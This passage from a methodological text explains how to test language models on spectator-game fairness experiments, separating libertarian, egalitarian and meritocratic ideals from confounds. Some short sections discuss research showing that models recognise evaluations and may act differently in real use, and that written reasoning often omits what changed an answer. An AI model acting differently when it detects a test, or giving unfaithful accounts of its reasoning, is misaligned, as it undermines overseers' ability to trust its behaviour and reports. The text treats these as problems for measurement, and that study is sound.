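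Requiring an active choice helps with human spectators, who might otherwise click past the question. Preuss and colleagues pre-selected no option and listed the divisions horizontally so that none was at the top, yet 23 per cent of the MBA students still left a lottery winner with everything. A model has to name an option anyway, and naming the current division saves it no effort. If it prefers to leave the division unchanged, the cause is more likely to be the wording or a learned habit of not interfering. A list without a "no change" option rules out only the wording.

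A researcher can separate a libertarian ideal from reluctance to transfer money by crediting the money to the wrong worker. Suppose worker A won the 6 dollars in a lottery, but a payment error credited them to worker B, and neither worker has seen the payment. Respecting the earnings now requires a transfer. To test a third explanation, deference to whoever set the pay, the researcher can instead have the company that ran the lottery say that it would now prefer an equal split.

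| Luck case | Libertarian | Reluctant to intervene | Deferential to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A won and holds the 6 dollars | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| A won, but B holds the money by mistake | 6 and 0 | 0 and 6 | 6 and 0 |
| A won and holds the money, but the company prefers an equal split | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 3 each |

The prompt for the payment error should state that the spectator may choose any division. Otherwise a model might treat the case as a bookkeeping correction and return the money to A without applying a fairness ideal.

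### Splitting the money equally

An equal split in the Merit treatment counts as egalitarian, but a model might also choose it because it is the least likely to look biased or has the most familiar numbers. It is also the middle option in the usual list of seven divisions, so a model that tends to pick the middle option would look egalitarian with that list but not with a list of four that runs from 6 and 0 to 3 and 3.

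Srinivasan and colleagues wrote a version that can separate equal pay from equal-looking numbers. The spectator divides the 6 dollars between a base payment, which both workers receive, and a top-up for the more productive one. A base of 3 with no top-up pays both workers equally, while a base of 2 with a top-up of 2 looks balanced but gives A 4 dollars and B 2. They designed it to study minimum wages and similar policies, but it suits a language model well because the words and numbers that usually accompany an equal split now accompany an unequal one.

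An uneven pot can also help distinguish a preference for equal pay from a preference for round numbers. If two workers share 7.30 dollars, equal pay is 3.65 each, but a model that favors round numbers may choose 4.00 and 3.30. The list of options should include both divisions so that the model doesn't have to calculate either.

Equal pay remains the safest answer in both cases, so neither separates an egalitarian from a model that avoids controversy. Removing the equal option can separate them. Suppose the only choices are 5 dollars for the better performer and 1 for the other, or 2 for the better performer and 4 for the other. An egalitarian should choose the second division because it is closer to equality, with an implemented Gini of 0.33 instead of 0.67. A model that avoids controversy should choose the first, because paying the better performer less is hard to defend in public.

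A researcher can also tell the model that most earlier spectators gave more to the better performer, which makes the equal split the unpopular choice. Hosseini and Khanna found that similar information changed the most frequent answer of every model they tested, so popularity is worth testing as an explanation.

| Merit case | Egalitarian | Avoids controversy | Drawn to familiar numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
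| Base pay and top-up | base 3, top-up 0 | base 3, top-up 0 | base 2, top-up 2 |
| 7.30 dollars to divide | 3.65 each | 3.65 each | 4.00 and 3.30 |
| Only 5 and 1, or 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 5 and 1 | no prediction |
| Most spectators favoured the better performer | 3 each | more to the better performer | 3 each |

Adding a third worker removes the stock answer of "fifty-fifty". It also exposes a conflict within meritocracy that can't appear with two. *What is fair?* (Dwenger, Sjursen and Vietz, 2024) distinguishes the principle that people who perform equally should receive equal pay from the principle that people who perform better should receive more. Often no available policy satisfies both.

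A meritocrat who cares most about equal pay for equal performance can make the same choice as an egalitarian. Suppose A and B did equally well, C did worse, and the spectator must choose between paying everyone 4 dollars and paying A 6, B 4 and C 2. The equal plan doesn't reward A and B for doing better than C. The unequal plan does, but it pays A more than B for the same performance, so this meritocrat picks the equal plan. To tell the two apart, a researcher can add a plan that pays A and B 5 dollars each and C 2. The meritocrat switches to it and the egalitarian does not.

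In a large experiment in the United States, Dwenger and colleagues found that people differed widely in which principle they preferred, and that Republican supporters were more likely to prefer rewarding performance. Many participants gave up substantial amounts of their own money to implement their choice, which partly answers the old objection that spectators never have to sacrifice anything for a principle. In a follow-up registered as *Fair versus Unfair Inequality* (Dwenger, Sjursen and Vietz, 2025), the same researchers planned to vary the cost across 6,000 spectators and look for the point at which people abandon their preferred principle. Some would pay to implement equality, some would pay to reward performance, and others would pay nothing. This test has no real equivalent for a language model, because a model can describe such a sacrifice but can't make one.

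Doubt about who really performed better can also produce an equal split, even from a committed meritocrat.

### Rewarding the better performer

A model that splits a lottery prize equally in one prompt and favours the better performer in another shows the meritocratic pattern, but it may be responding to the vocabulary. The two prompts differ by one sentence, which contains words such as "performance" or "productive" that usually accompany praise and higher pay.

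A model may favour a worker because the prompt uses words like "productive", and giving raw numbers instead removes much of this effect. The prompt can state that worker A recognised 41 codes and worker B 29, and that the 6 dollars went to whoever recognised more. A meritocrat still favours A. A second test keeps the word "productive" but makes it uninformative, by saying that both workers were productive and that A won the earnings in a lottery. A meritocrat then splits the money equally, while a model that reacts to the word may leave A with more.

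A model might give more money to whoever has the larger number, regardless of what it measures. A timed task can check for this bias because the better performer has the smaller number, as when A finishes in 29 seconds and B in 41. Lottery tickets numbered 41 and 29 provide another check, because a meritocrat should ignore the ticket numbers.

The size of the gap is a less reliable test, because many people who reward performance ignore the winning margin. *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Markets*, an experiment on contests in which the winner receives everything, found that most participants considered the result fair whatever the margin. They seemed to think that the winner deserved all the earnings because performance had determined them. A model that gives A the same share after a result of 41 to 40 as after 41 to 29 may be applying this view, so its choices don't show that it is reacting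 to words.

The model may also have been trained on text about the experiment. Benchmark contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, and the risk is high for the spectator task. Besides the original article, the public registrations by Valasek, by Valasek and colleagues, and by Srinivasan and colleagues reproduce much of the wording, including the opening contrast with traditional survey questions.

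Research on software benchmarks shows one way to detect such exposure. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models descriptions of software faults from a well-known benchmark and asked which file contained each fault, without showing them the code. The models named the right file in up to 76 per cent of cases, compared with up to 53 per cent for projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that the models had memorised some of the benchmark material.

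The spectator task has a similar marker in an apparent misprint in the article's appendix, which gives worker B 1 dollar instead of 3 in the last Efficiency option. A researcher can give a model the first three options and ask it to complete the list. If the model writes 1 instead of the 3 that fits the pattern, it has probably seen the appendix. An answer of 3 proves little, since a model can learn from summaries that people distinguish luck from merit without memorising the instructions.

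Even if a model can describe the study, that doesn't show its choices come from it. An economist who has read the article can still apply their own fairness ideal. A better test is to change every detail that could identify the study while keeping the moral structure: harvest work instead of codes, 90 pesos instead of 6 dollars, and a different order of information.

| Case | Meritocratic ideal | Reaction to "productive" | Recall of the experiment |
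|---|---|---|---|
| Published Merit wording | more to A | more to A | more to A |
| Raw numbers in the published setting | more to A | equal split | more to A |
| Lottery, with both workers called productive | equal split | more to A | equal split |
| New task and currency, with the word "productive" | more to A | more to A | no clear pattern |

A model may recognise even an unfamiliar case as a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to estimate the probability that each was a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 0.83 chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, compared with 0.92 for a human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. Models have become much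 more capable since then, so a researcher should assume that a current one can recognise a story about worker A and worker B as an experiment.

Whether a model recognizes the experiment matters most when the researcher wants to predict its ordinary advice, because it might give a textbook answer in an experiment and a different one to a manager. Lukk's results give some reason for concern, since the models treated claimants less equally when the comparison was harder to spot. Recognition matters less when the researcher is comparing the model with human spectators, who also knew they were taking part in research.

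To check whether a model's choices depend on recognizing a test, a researcher can write the same case at several levels of realism, from the bare experiment to a manager's message with a deadline and a partly relevant attachment. The model rates in separate conversations how likely each version is to be a test, because asking in the same conversation before the choice would itself suggest one. If the model applies a fairness ideal, the difference between how much it redistributes earnings from luck and earnings from merit should stay about the same across versions. If the difference shrinks as the ratings fall, recognizing the test probably contributes to it, although the added details could also change which split the model treats as fair.

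### Caring about the total

A spectator may care less about who deserves the money than about how much of it there is. In the formula introduced earlier, y = m − c/β, this concern appears only in the last term, the cost of redistribution divided by the weight on fairness, which is zero in the Luck treatment. Subtracting the choice in the Efficiency treatment from the choice in the Luck treatment therefore removes the fairness ideal and leaves the concern for the total:

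y(Luck) − y(Efficiency) = c/β

The implemented Gini equals 1 − 2y as long as A keeps at least half, so c/β is half the rise in Gini. Preuss and colleagues found that the cost raised the Gini by 0.188 across all the MBA students' choices, which gives a c/β of about 0.09. Among Americans in the general population, the Gini rose by 0.011, which gives a c/β of about 0.006, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Transfers destroyed money at the same rate in both experiments, so the difference comes from how heavily each group weighs fairness relative to waste. These averages understate the concern about waste among people who face a trade-off, because they include libertarians, who leave everything with A in both treatments and so show no change in Gini.

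The subtraction can't distinguish a libertarian from a spectator who cares only about total income. Both choose 6 and 0 in the Efficiency treatment. The second spectator has no preference in the Luck treatment, but also matches the libertarian there if they leave the initial split unchanged.

Reversing the cost of redistribution, so that transfers raise total income, distinguishes a libertarian from someone who maximises the total. Suppose each dollar taken from A gives B 2 dollars, so the options for A and B are 6 and 0, 4 and 4, 2 and 8, or 0 and 12. The cost c is now negative, and concern for the total pushes B's share above m. A libertarian still chooses 6 and 0, but someone who maximises total income chooses 0 and 12.

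Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, are harder to recognise. Almås and colleagues point out that a utilitarian equalises completely in the Luck treatment, on the common assumption that each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before (diminishing marginal utility). A utilitarian also ignores the source of inequality and splits equally in Merit, so the type estimator counts them as egalitarian.

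Transfer costs expose the difference if a person's well-being is the square root of the dollars they receive in the experiment. In the Efficiency treatment, a split of $4 and $1 gives a total well-being of 2 + 1 = 3, while $2 each gives 2.83. The utilitarian therefore accepts some inequality to avoid waste. When transfers create money, a split of $2 and $8 gives 4.24, more than the 4 from an equal division of $4 each.

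| Spectator | Transfers destroy money | Transfers are free | Transfers create money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Maximises total income | 6 and 0 | no preference | 0 and 12 |
| Utilitarian (square root) | 4 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 8 |
| Egalitarian with a high β | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

A meritocrat with a high β would make the same choices as the egalitarian here, because luck caused the inequality in all three cases. The utilitarian's choices depend on what other money the calculation includes. If it includes each worker's 2-dollar participation fee, leaving A with everything is slightly better than 4 and 1 when transfers destroy money, so the utilitarian chooses as a libertarian would.

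Almås and colleagues conclude that their participants were not utilitarians, because performance changed their choices and the cost of redistribution hardly did. This conclusion is about the population as a whole, so some of the people counted as egalitarians could still have been utilitarians. A researcher can check directly whether a model is utilitarian by running all three costs in both Luck and Merit.

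Concern for the total can also lead a model to make the same choices as a meritocratic ideal would, if the model treats rewards for performance as encouragement to work harder. The original instructions and the sample prompt make this motive unlikely, since the workers learn about the payment only after the task. Belguise and colleagues tested a related idea, that Chinese spectators value merit because it increases what there is to share. They added a case in which giving more to the better performer reduced the total, and the students' choices did not support the idea. The same case can be used to test a model. If the model favours the better performer only when this does not reduce the total, its choices give the total priority over desert, at least for a reduction of the size tested.

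### What a model's stated reasons can add

Asking the model why it chose a division would be much quicker than inferring its ideal from its choices, but an explanation requested after the choice is weak evidence. The model produces it as a plausible continuation of a conversation that already contains the answer, and could defend an answer the researcher had inserted just as fluently. This applies even when the explanation seems to reveal a meritocratic or egalitarian ideal, for example by saying that the lottery winner did nothing to deserve the money.

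Reasoning written before the choice is more promising, since the model generates its answer from a text that includes that reasoning. But the reasoning can leave out what changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in an average of 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These models date from early 2025 and the rates may differ for newer ones, but a researcher has no grounds for assuming that a new model's reasoning includes every influence on its answer.

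The same method works for the spectator task. The hint could be a remark that most spectators split equally, or the position of the equal split in the list. If adding the hint increases equal splits from 20 to 60 per cent of runs while human dignity remains the only reason stated, that reason is at best incomplete, which a researcher could not tell from the reasoning alone.

Stated reasons are still useful for deciding what to test next. Suppose a model splits equally in Merit and writes that the difference in output may have been tiny. That reason predicts an unequal division once the prompt says that A recognised 41 codes and B only 12. If the model still splits equally, the size of the gap does not explain its choice. Similarly, if a model writes that A "earned" a lottery prize, that reason predicts that the model will return the money to A after the payment error.

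Some models let a researcher write the beginning of their answer, which makes it possible to test whether a stated reason affects the division. The researcher takes reasoning that led to an equal split, replaces a sentence about tiny differences with one about equal respect, and lets the model finish. If the division stays the same after many such replacements, the original reason had little influence on it. If removing a reason regularly changes the division, that reason affects the choice when it appears in the text, though an unstated factor may have led the model to write it.

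## Where a model draws the line between luck and effort

In the Luck and Merit treatments, the spectator knows exactly what caused the inequality, but the manager dividing a bonus between two salespeople does not. One salesperson may also have worked harder because they had the richer district. Two meritocratic advisers can recommend different bonuses here because they estimate the role of luck differently or handle uncertainty about it differently. Economists have studied these complications with human spectators, and a researcher can turn each experiment into a series of prompts that increase the role of luck step by step.

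### When nobody knows what decided the earnings

Suppose worker A has 6 dollars and worker B has nothing. There is a 50 per cent chance that performance decided this and a 50 per cent chance that a coin flip did. Since a coin flip picks the better performer half the time, the chance that A did better is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. A meritocrat who thinks that the better performer deserves all 6 dollars can go wrong in two ways:

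| Choice | If A did better (75%) | If B did better (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave 6 dollars with A | no error | 6 dollars wrong |
| Give each 3 dollars | 3 dollars wrong | 3 dollars wrong |

Leaving the money with A minimizes the chance of an error, while splitting it equally guarantees an error but halves the size of the worst one. A meritocrat who is strongly averse to large errors will therefore split the money equally, as an egalitarian would.

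Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2021), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, express this trade-off as an expected loss. Let p be the chance that A did better and y the share of the money that goes to B:

expected loss = p × y^α + (1 − p) × (1 − y)^α

The number α (alpha) determines how quickly the loss grows with the size of the error. At α = 1, an error of 6 dollars is twice as bad as one of 3 dollars, and at α = 2 it is four times as bad. For α above 1, the loss is smallest at:

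y = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(1/(α − 1)))

With p at 75 per cent, a meritocrat with α = 1 gives B nothing, one with α = 2 gives B 1.50 dollars, and one with α = 10 gives B 2.82 dollars, almost an equal split. The earlier model of the spectator, with its squared discomfort, corresponds to α = 2.

To estimate α, Cappelen and colleagues had 222 students at George Mason University add up two-digit numbers. In each pair, one student earned 20 dollars and the other nothing. Each student then acted as a spectator for another pair and chose how to divide that pair's earnings for each of seven probabilities that performance had decided them: 0, 1, 10, 50, 90, 99 and 100 per cent. The spectators knew that one of the seven was the true probability for the pair they were judging, but not which one.

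When the high earner had certainly performed better, 76 per cent of the students gave that person more than half of the money, and the researchers classed them as meritocrats. On average, these students moved 11.5 per cent to the low earner in that case, and 47.4 per cent when a coin flip had certainly decided the earnings. When the cause was uncertain, they disagreed widely. Their median α was 2.5, and two thirds had an α above 2, but some were close to 1 and others were extremely averse to large errors. A student's α was unrelated to how much they thought the better performer deserved. So knowing that a model is a meritocrat isn't enough to predict what it will recommend when the cause is uncertain.

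The researchers also asked about 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Norway a shorter question. Andrew and Bob had done a job, and the better performer was to receive a 200-dollar bonus. There was a 75 per cent chance that Andrew had done better. Respondents gave Andrew 67 per cent of the bonus on average, and only 15 per cent of them gave him all of it. Americans gave him more than Norwegians did (70 against 64 per cent), so part of the difference between the two countries may come from how people handle uncertainty.

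This question suits a language model because it states the probability directly and asks the respondent to assume everyone agrees that the better performer deserves the full bonus. A model might ignore that assumption, so a researcher should also run the question with Andrew certain to have done better. A model that still splits equally is applying an egalitarian rule, or at least is not reacting to doubt about who did better. The researcher should look at individual runs as well as the average. A model that gives Bob a third of the money every time has an α of about 2.6, but a model that splits equally in two thirds of its runs and gives Bob nothing in the rest gives him the same average share.

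### Estimating performance from earnings

Spectators usually have to work out the probabilities themselves. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, studied what happens when they do this badly. In their experiment, a worker's earnings equalled the number of letter codes the worker had solved plus a random number that could be positive or negative. High earnings were therefore a sign of good performance, but also of good luck. The best estimate of a worker's performance lies between the worker's earnings and the average performance of all workers:

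estimated performance = (1 − u) × average + u × earnings

The correct weight u on earnings depends on how much performance and luck vary. In this experiment the two varied by similar amounts, and the correct weight was 0.56. Some people ignore the earnings (u = 0), which the researchers call signal neglect. Others take the earnings at face value (u = 1) and ignore what they know about the average and the role of luck, which is base-rate neglect.

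Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average worker solves 60 codes, A has earned 80 points and B has earned 40. Three meritocrats who all want to divide the 120 points in proportion to performance reach different answers:

| Meritocrat | Estimate for A and B | Points for A and B | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal neglect | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | egalitarian |
| Correct estimate | 71 and 49 | 71 and 49 | meritocrat |
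| Base-rate neglect | 80 and 40 | 80 and 40 | libertarian |

The spectators were 425 first-year students at a business school in Bergen, Norway, who each divided the earnings of ten pairs. In half of the design they had full information about performance and luck, and in the other half they saw only the earnings. Average inequality was about the same in both halves. Without full information, equal splits became 6 percentage points more common and leaving the earnings untouched became 10 points more common, which is what the two kinds of neglect would produce.

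The researchers then estimated the share of people of each type with two statistical models. In one, they assumed that everybody estimated performance correctly, and in the other, they let the weight u differ between people.

| | Full information only | All students, correct estimates assumed | All students, errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meritocrats | 81.1% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| Egalitarians | 4.3% | 11.2% | 3.9% |
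| Libertarians | 14.6% | 24.0% | 14.9% |

The analysis that assumed students' estimates were correct classified about a sixth of them as egalitarians or libertarians when they were probably meritocrats with mistaken beliefs. The version that allowed for errors fitted the choices much better and reproduced the shares of each type found among students who had full information. The researchers also paid students for accurate guesses about each worker's performance, and these guesses implied much the same spread of u as the choices did. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the students guessed after choosing and may have wanted their guesses to match.

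### Separating a model's beliefs from its ideal

A researcher can use three prompts in separate conversations to find out whether a model's division reflects its beliefs about the workers' performance or its fairness ideal. The first prompt includes the earnings, the average and the size of the random part, and requests only an estimate of each worker's performance. The second includes the same facts but requests a division. The third also requests a division, and adds that A solved 71 codes and B solved 49.

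Suppose a model that is shown only the earnings gives each worker 60 points. If it estimates that both solved 60 codes, and switches to 71 and 49 points when shown their actual performance, it is a meritocrat that neglected the earnings. If it still gives each worker 60 points when shown their performance, it is following an egalitarian rule. The same comparison separates a libertarian from a meritocrat with base-rate neglect, since only the libertarian still leaves A with 80 points once performance is shown.

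Researchers disagree about how well models make such estimates. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed the rule more consistently. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models came fairly close to it by default, but deviated in predictable ways even when told to follow it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) covers a wider range of scenarios and concludes that models generally violate the rule when they update beliefs within a conversation.

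A model may also make a good estimate and then not use it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models used base rates quite accurately in a scenario about doctors and nurses, then judged a person who reasoned the same way to be incompetent and immoral. A model that judges this way might calculate that A probably did better and still consider it improper to pay A more based on a probability.

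A model's choice may not depend on the estimate it states. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. They trained simple statistical detectors to read the hidden fact from the models' internal activity. In four of five tests, these readings were more accurate than the models' answers to a direct question. The models also often failed to choose the best action given either the internal reading or the stated answer. Information written into the prompt influenced their actions more than the internal readings did. This is a reason to rely more on the prompt that states performance than on the one that asks for an estimate. The main tests used models with at most 70 billion parameters, well below the largest current systems, and games in which the model played to win.

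### When luck and merit both contribute

Sometimes the spectator knows how much of the workers' pay depended on luck and how much on performance. In *The merit primacy effect*, Cappelen, Moene and colleagues (2017) showed 1,005 American spectators pairs of workers who had done ten minutes of work for a total of 6 dollars. A lottery decided the pay for some of the minutes, and performance decided the pay for the rest. In one version, the lottery covered nine minutes and 5.40 dollars, and performance covered one minute and 60 cents. The analysis included only pairs in which the same worker had won both parts, so one worker always started with all 6 dollars.

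The researchers use a proportional rule as a benchmark. Under this rule, if performance decided 10 per cent of the earnings, the fair share lies 10 per cent of the way from the share spectators choose under pure luck to the share they choose under pure merit.

| Earnings decided by performance | Share left to the high earner | Proportional rule | Equal splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | – | 68% |
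| 10% | 68% | 57% | 22% |
| 90% | 79% | 71% | 18% |
| 100% | 72% | – | 28% |

One minute of merit moved the high earner's average share about three quarters of the way from the pure-luck result to the pure-merit result. One minute of luck should have lowered the share slightly, but the high earner received more than under pure merit. Cappelen and colleagues call this the merit primacy effect, in which people give merit more than its proportional weight when both causes are present. Liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern, as did men and women.

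The increase at 90 per cent may also have occurred because the high earner in the mixed versions had come first twice, and spectators found two wins more convincing than one. A researcher can test this with a model by using pairs that the human analysis left out. In one such pair, A might win 5.40 dollars in the lottery while B does better in the minute that paid 60 cents. A meritocrat who applies the proportional rule, and thinks the better performer deserves all the performance pay, splits the lottery money equally and leaves B the 60 cents, so A gets 2.70 dollars and B gets 3.30. A model that gives merit primacy would give B clearly more than 3.30 dollars, while one that favours whoever has more money would give A more than B.

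A prompt should make clear whether "10 per cent" means that performance decided a tenth of the money or had a one in ten chance of deciding all of it, because people may respond differently to the two. In the George Mason experiment, raising a very small chance that performance had decided everything hardly changed the students' choices. A small but certain contribution from performance, however, changed the American spectators' choices a great deal.

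### When luck changes how hard people work

Luck can also give one person more reason to make an effort. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2021) hired workers to find email addresses and used a lottery to set their pay at 50 or 10 cents per task. Workers who knew they had the high rate completed 16.8 tasks on average, and those who knew they had the low rate completed 5.0.

Andre then asked 653 American spectators to divide the earnings of a high-rate worker and a low-rate worker in seven scenarios, ranging from one worker doing all 50 tasks to the other doing all 50. Half of the spectators learned that the workers had known their rates from the start, and the other half that the workers had found out only after finishing, when the rates could no longer influence their effort.

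The spectators corrected for the unequal rates. When the workers had not known the rates, the low-rate worker received 44.1 per cent of the money on average, compared with 31.9 per cent without redistribution. But spectators gave the low-rate worker no measurable extra compensation when the low rate had also discouraged effort, and the sample was large enough to rule out an increase of one percentage point or more.

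Spectators knew that low rates discouraged effort, and they slightly overestimated how much the rates mattered. Drawing their attention to this effect just before the decision did not change their choices, but telling them how many tasks their particular low-rate worker would have completed at the high rate did. Without that information, many spectators relied on the one thing they knew for certain, the number of tasks each worker had done.

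Even with that information, spectators disagreed. Andre distinguishes actual-choice meritocrats, who reward the work people did, from comparable-choice meritocrats, who reward the work people would have done in equal circumstances. An estimated 40 per cent of spectators were actual-choice meritocrats, 28 per cent comparable-choice meritocrats, 16 per cent libertarians and 15 per cent egalitarians. The standard Luck and Merit treatments can't separate the two kinds of meritocrat.

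An invented case can show where a model draws the line between luck and effort. Worker A did 30 tasks at 50 cents each and worker B did 10 at 10 cents each, so the model has $16 to divide between them. Both workers knew their rates, and B would have done 18 tasks at 50 cents.

| Fairness ideal | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | $15 | $1 |
| Actual-choice meritocrat | $12 | $4 |
| Comparable-choice meritocrat | $10 | $6 |
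| Egalitarian | $8 | $8 |

The researcher should also run the case without the sentence about the 18 tasks. A model that gives B 6 dollars with the sentence and 4 without it applies the comparable-choice principle only when given proof. Nobody can supply that proof for a real employee with a poor district, so the model would give the same advice as an actual-choice meritocrat.

### Lucky opportunities and inherited earnings

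In Andre's experiment, the disadvantaged worker did less, but unequal opportunity can also make the worker who did more lose. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, multiplied each worker's output by a random number between 1 and 4 and gave 5 dollars to the worker with the higher score. A worker with 20 completed tasks and a multiplier of 1.2 scores 24 and loses to one with 10 tasks and a multiplier of 3, who scores 30. Other pairs had no multipliers but had a stated chance that a coin flip had picked the winner. The researchers could compare the multipliers ("lucky opportunities") with the coin flips ("lucky outcomes") because they calculated the probability that the better performer had lost in each pair.

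The 1,170 spectators, a representative American sample, moved an average of 27.6 per cent of the money to the loser when luck came from a coin flip and 23.4 per cent when it came from multipliers. The gap was largest when the better performer had a 25 to 30 per cent chance of having lost. Spectators then moved 34.5 per cent with coin flips and 22.8 per cent with multipliers.

Most of the gap seems to come from poor estimates of the probability that the better performer lost. Spectators reacted to the difference between the multipliers, so they treated 2 against 1 like 3 against 2, even though the probability is 46 per cent in the first case and 38 per cent in the second. The probability also rises steeply at first, reaching about 20 per cent when the multipliers differ by only 0.5. When Preuss and colleagues stated the probability, the gap shrank and remained statistically significant at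 only two of the twelve levels of luck.

The same comparison works for a model. If it redistributes less with multipliers than with coin flips, and the difference disappears once the prompt states the probability, the model misjudged the advantage. If the difference remains, the model may regard a head start as fairer than a lucky result.

Inherited earnings raise a different problem, because even when the spectator knows exactly who worked, the person who earned the money may want to pass it on to people who did nothing to deserve it. Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, had 543 American spectators divide 10 dollars between two people whose real-life friends had done the work. The spectators removed about 8 per cent of the inequality, compared with 5 per cent when the recipients had worked themselves and 80 per cent when luck had determined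 the earnings.

Freyer and Guenther contrast this with two studies in which the worker and the recipient were strangers and people treated the inequality much more like luck. A researcher could therefore change only the relationship in the prompt, from friend to parent to stranger. The model is judging the recipients' merit if it equalises in every version, and the workers' merit if it never equalises. The sums were small and the workers did not choose to give the money away, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people judge large estates.

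### The response curve

A response curve is a graph of how a spectator's choices change as luck becomes more likely to have decided the earnings. The horizontal axis shows the probability that luck decided the earnings, from 0 to 100 per cent, and the vertical axis shows the implemented Gini. The simplest version uses the pair with 6 dollars and a stated chance that a coin flip picked the winner. The loss formula then gives these values for meritocrats who think the better performer deserves everything:

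| Chance that a coin flip decided | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Libertarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meritocrat, α = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| Meritocrat, α = 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Meritocrat, α = 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Meritocrat, α = 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |

The egalitarian and libertarian curves are flat. A meritocrat's curve is a straight downward line at α = 2 and lies below that line when α is higher. A meritocrat who would give the better performer 5 of the 6 dollars has a curve of the same shape, with every value multiplied by 0.67. The weak meritocrats whom Preuss and colleagues found among MBA students would have a curve that slopes down but ends above zero, for example at 0.33 if they leave the winner of a coin flip with 4 dollars.

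The human averages from the coin-flip version of *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* match none of these lines. The Gini falls from roughly 0.74 under pure merit to 0.31 when the chance of a coin flip is between 50 and 60 per cent, then stays almost level. These values assume that nobody gave the loser more than half. The average can have this shape even if no single person's choices do, since libertarians raise it at the right-hand end and cautious meritocrats lower it in the middle. A model's average over runs can mislead in the same way, so the graph should show the spread of choices at each point.

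To draw the curve for a model, a researcher could use the seven probabilities from the George Mason experiment, with 200 runs for each. The model should be able to transfer fractions of a dollar. When there is a 50 per cent chance that a coin flip decided the outcome, 2 dollars is the best whole-dollar transfer for any α from 2 to just over 4, so a researcher would learn little from that choice about how strongly the model avoids large errors.

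Two pairs of curves are hard to separate. A meritocrat with a very high α differs from an egalitarian only when A has certainly done better, so that point needs the most runs. A meritocrat with α = 1 differs from a libertarian only when A and B are equally likely to have done better, and even there the meritocrat has no preference and might leave the money alone. The researcher can separate this second pair by adding cases where B probably did better. Suppose A holds the 6 dollars, but new evidence gives a 75 per cent chance that B did better. The libertarian still leaves everything with A, while the meritocrat with α = 1 gives everything to B.

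## How wording, role and language change the choices

A spectator may divide the money differently when the screen shows something different, even if the workers, the sum and the possible divisions stay the same. In *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, a study of 206 American spectators, Telle and Tjøtta (2023) found that adding one question greatly changed how spectators divided the money.

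### One extra question

Each spectator judged two people who had worked for ten minutes and then each received a lottery ticket worth either 4 dollars or nothing. Both had kept the ticket when they could have exchanged it for a guaranteed 1.40 dollars, and one won while the other lost. In the baseline version, the spectator typed how much to give the loser, from 0 to 400 points, each worth one cent. In the other version, the spectator first ticked "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and saw the number field only after ticking the first. Spectators could also type 0, so the extra question added no new outcome.

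| | Number field only | Extra question first |
|---|---|---|
| Left everything with the winner | 12.3% | 38.0% |
| Split equally | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Gave everything to the loser | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| Average transfer | $1.69 | $1.02 |
| Implemented Gini | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The Gini understates the change, because it is 1 whether the winner or the loser ends up with everything. If it were negative whenever the loser ended up with more, its average would have risen from 0.15 to 0.49.

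The 12 baseline spectators who gave the loser everything may have misunderstood the task. Two coders read their stated reasons and could classify the reasons of at most one spectator. The extra question may therefore have prevented some mistakes. But even if all such spectators would have moved nothing if they had understood the task, that would explain only about 10 of the 26 points by which the first row rose.

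In Telle and Tjøtta's experiment, 42.5 per cent of spectators left the lottery winner ahead by any amount in the baseline, and 63 per cent did so with the extra question. They ran only a lottery version, so their data alone don't show the share of spectators of each fairness type. Combining their data with the American Merit figures from Almås and colleagues (15.3 per cent equal splits, about 84 per cent favouring the better performer) gives a rough idea of how such a shift changes the estimated shares.

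| | Number field only | Extra question first |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | 15% | 15% |
| Meritocrats | 42% | 21% |
| Libertarians | 12% | 38% |
| Other | 31% | 26% |

The estimated share of libertarians triples and the share of meritocrats halves. The egalitarian share stays the same only because it comes from the Merit treatment, which this calculation holds fixed. In a full experiment, the extra question would appear in both treatments and might reduce equal splits in Merit too. Even if the question led every spectator in Merit to favour the better performer, the meritocratic share would be 37 per cent, still below the baseline estimate.

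### Dictator games with language models

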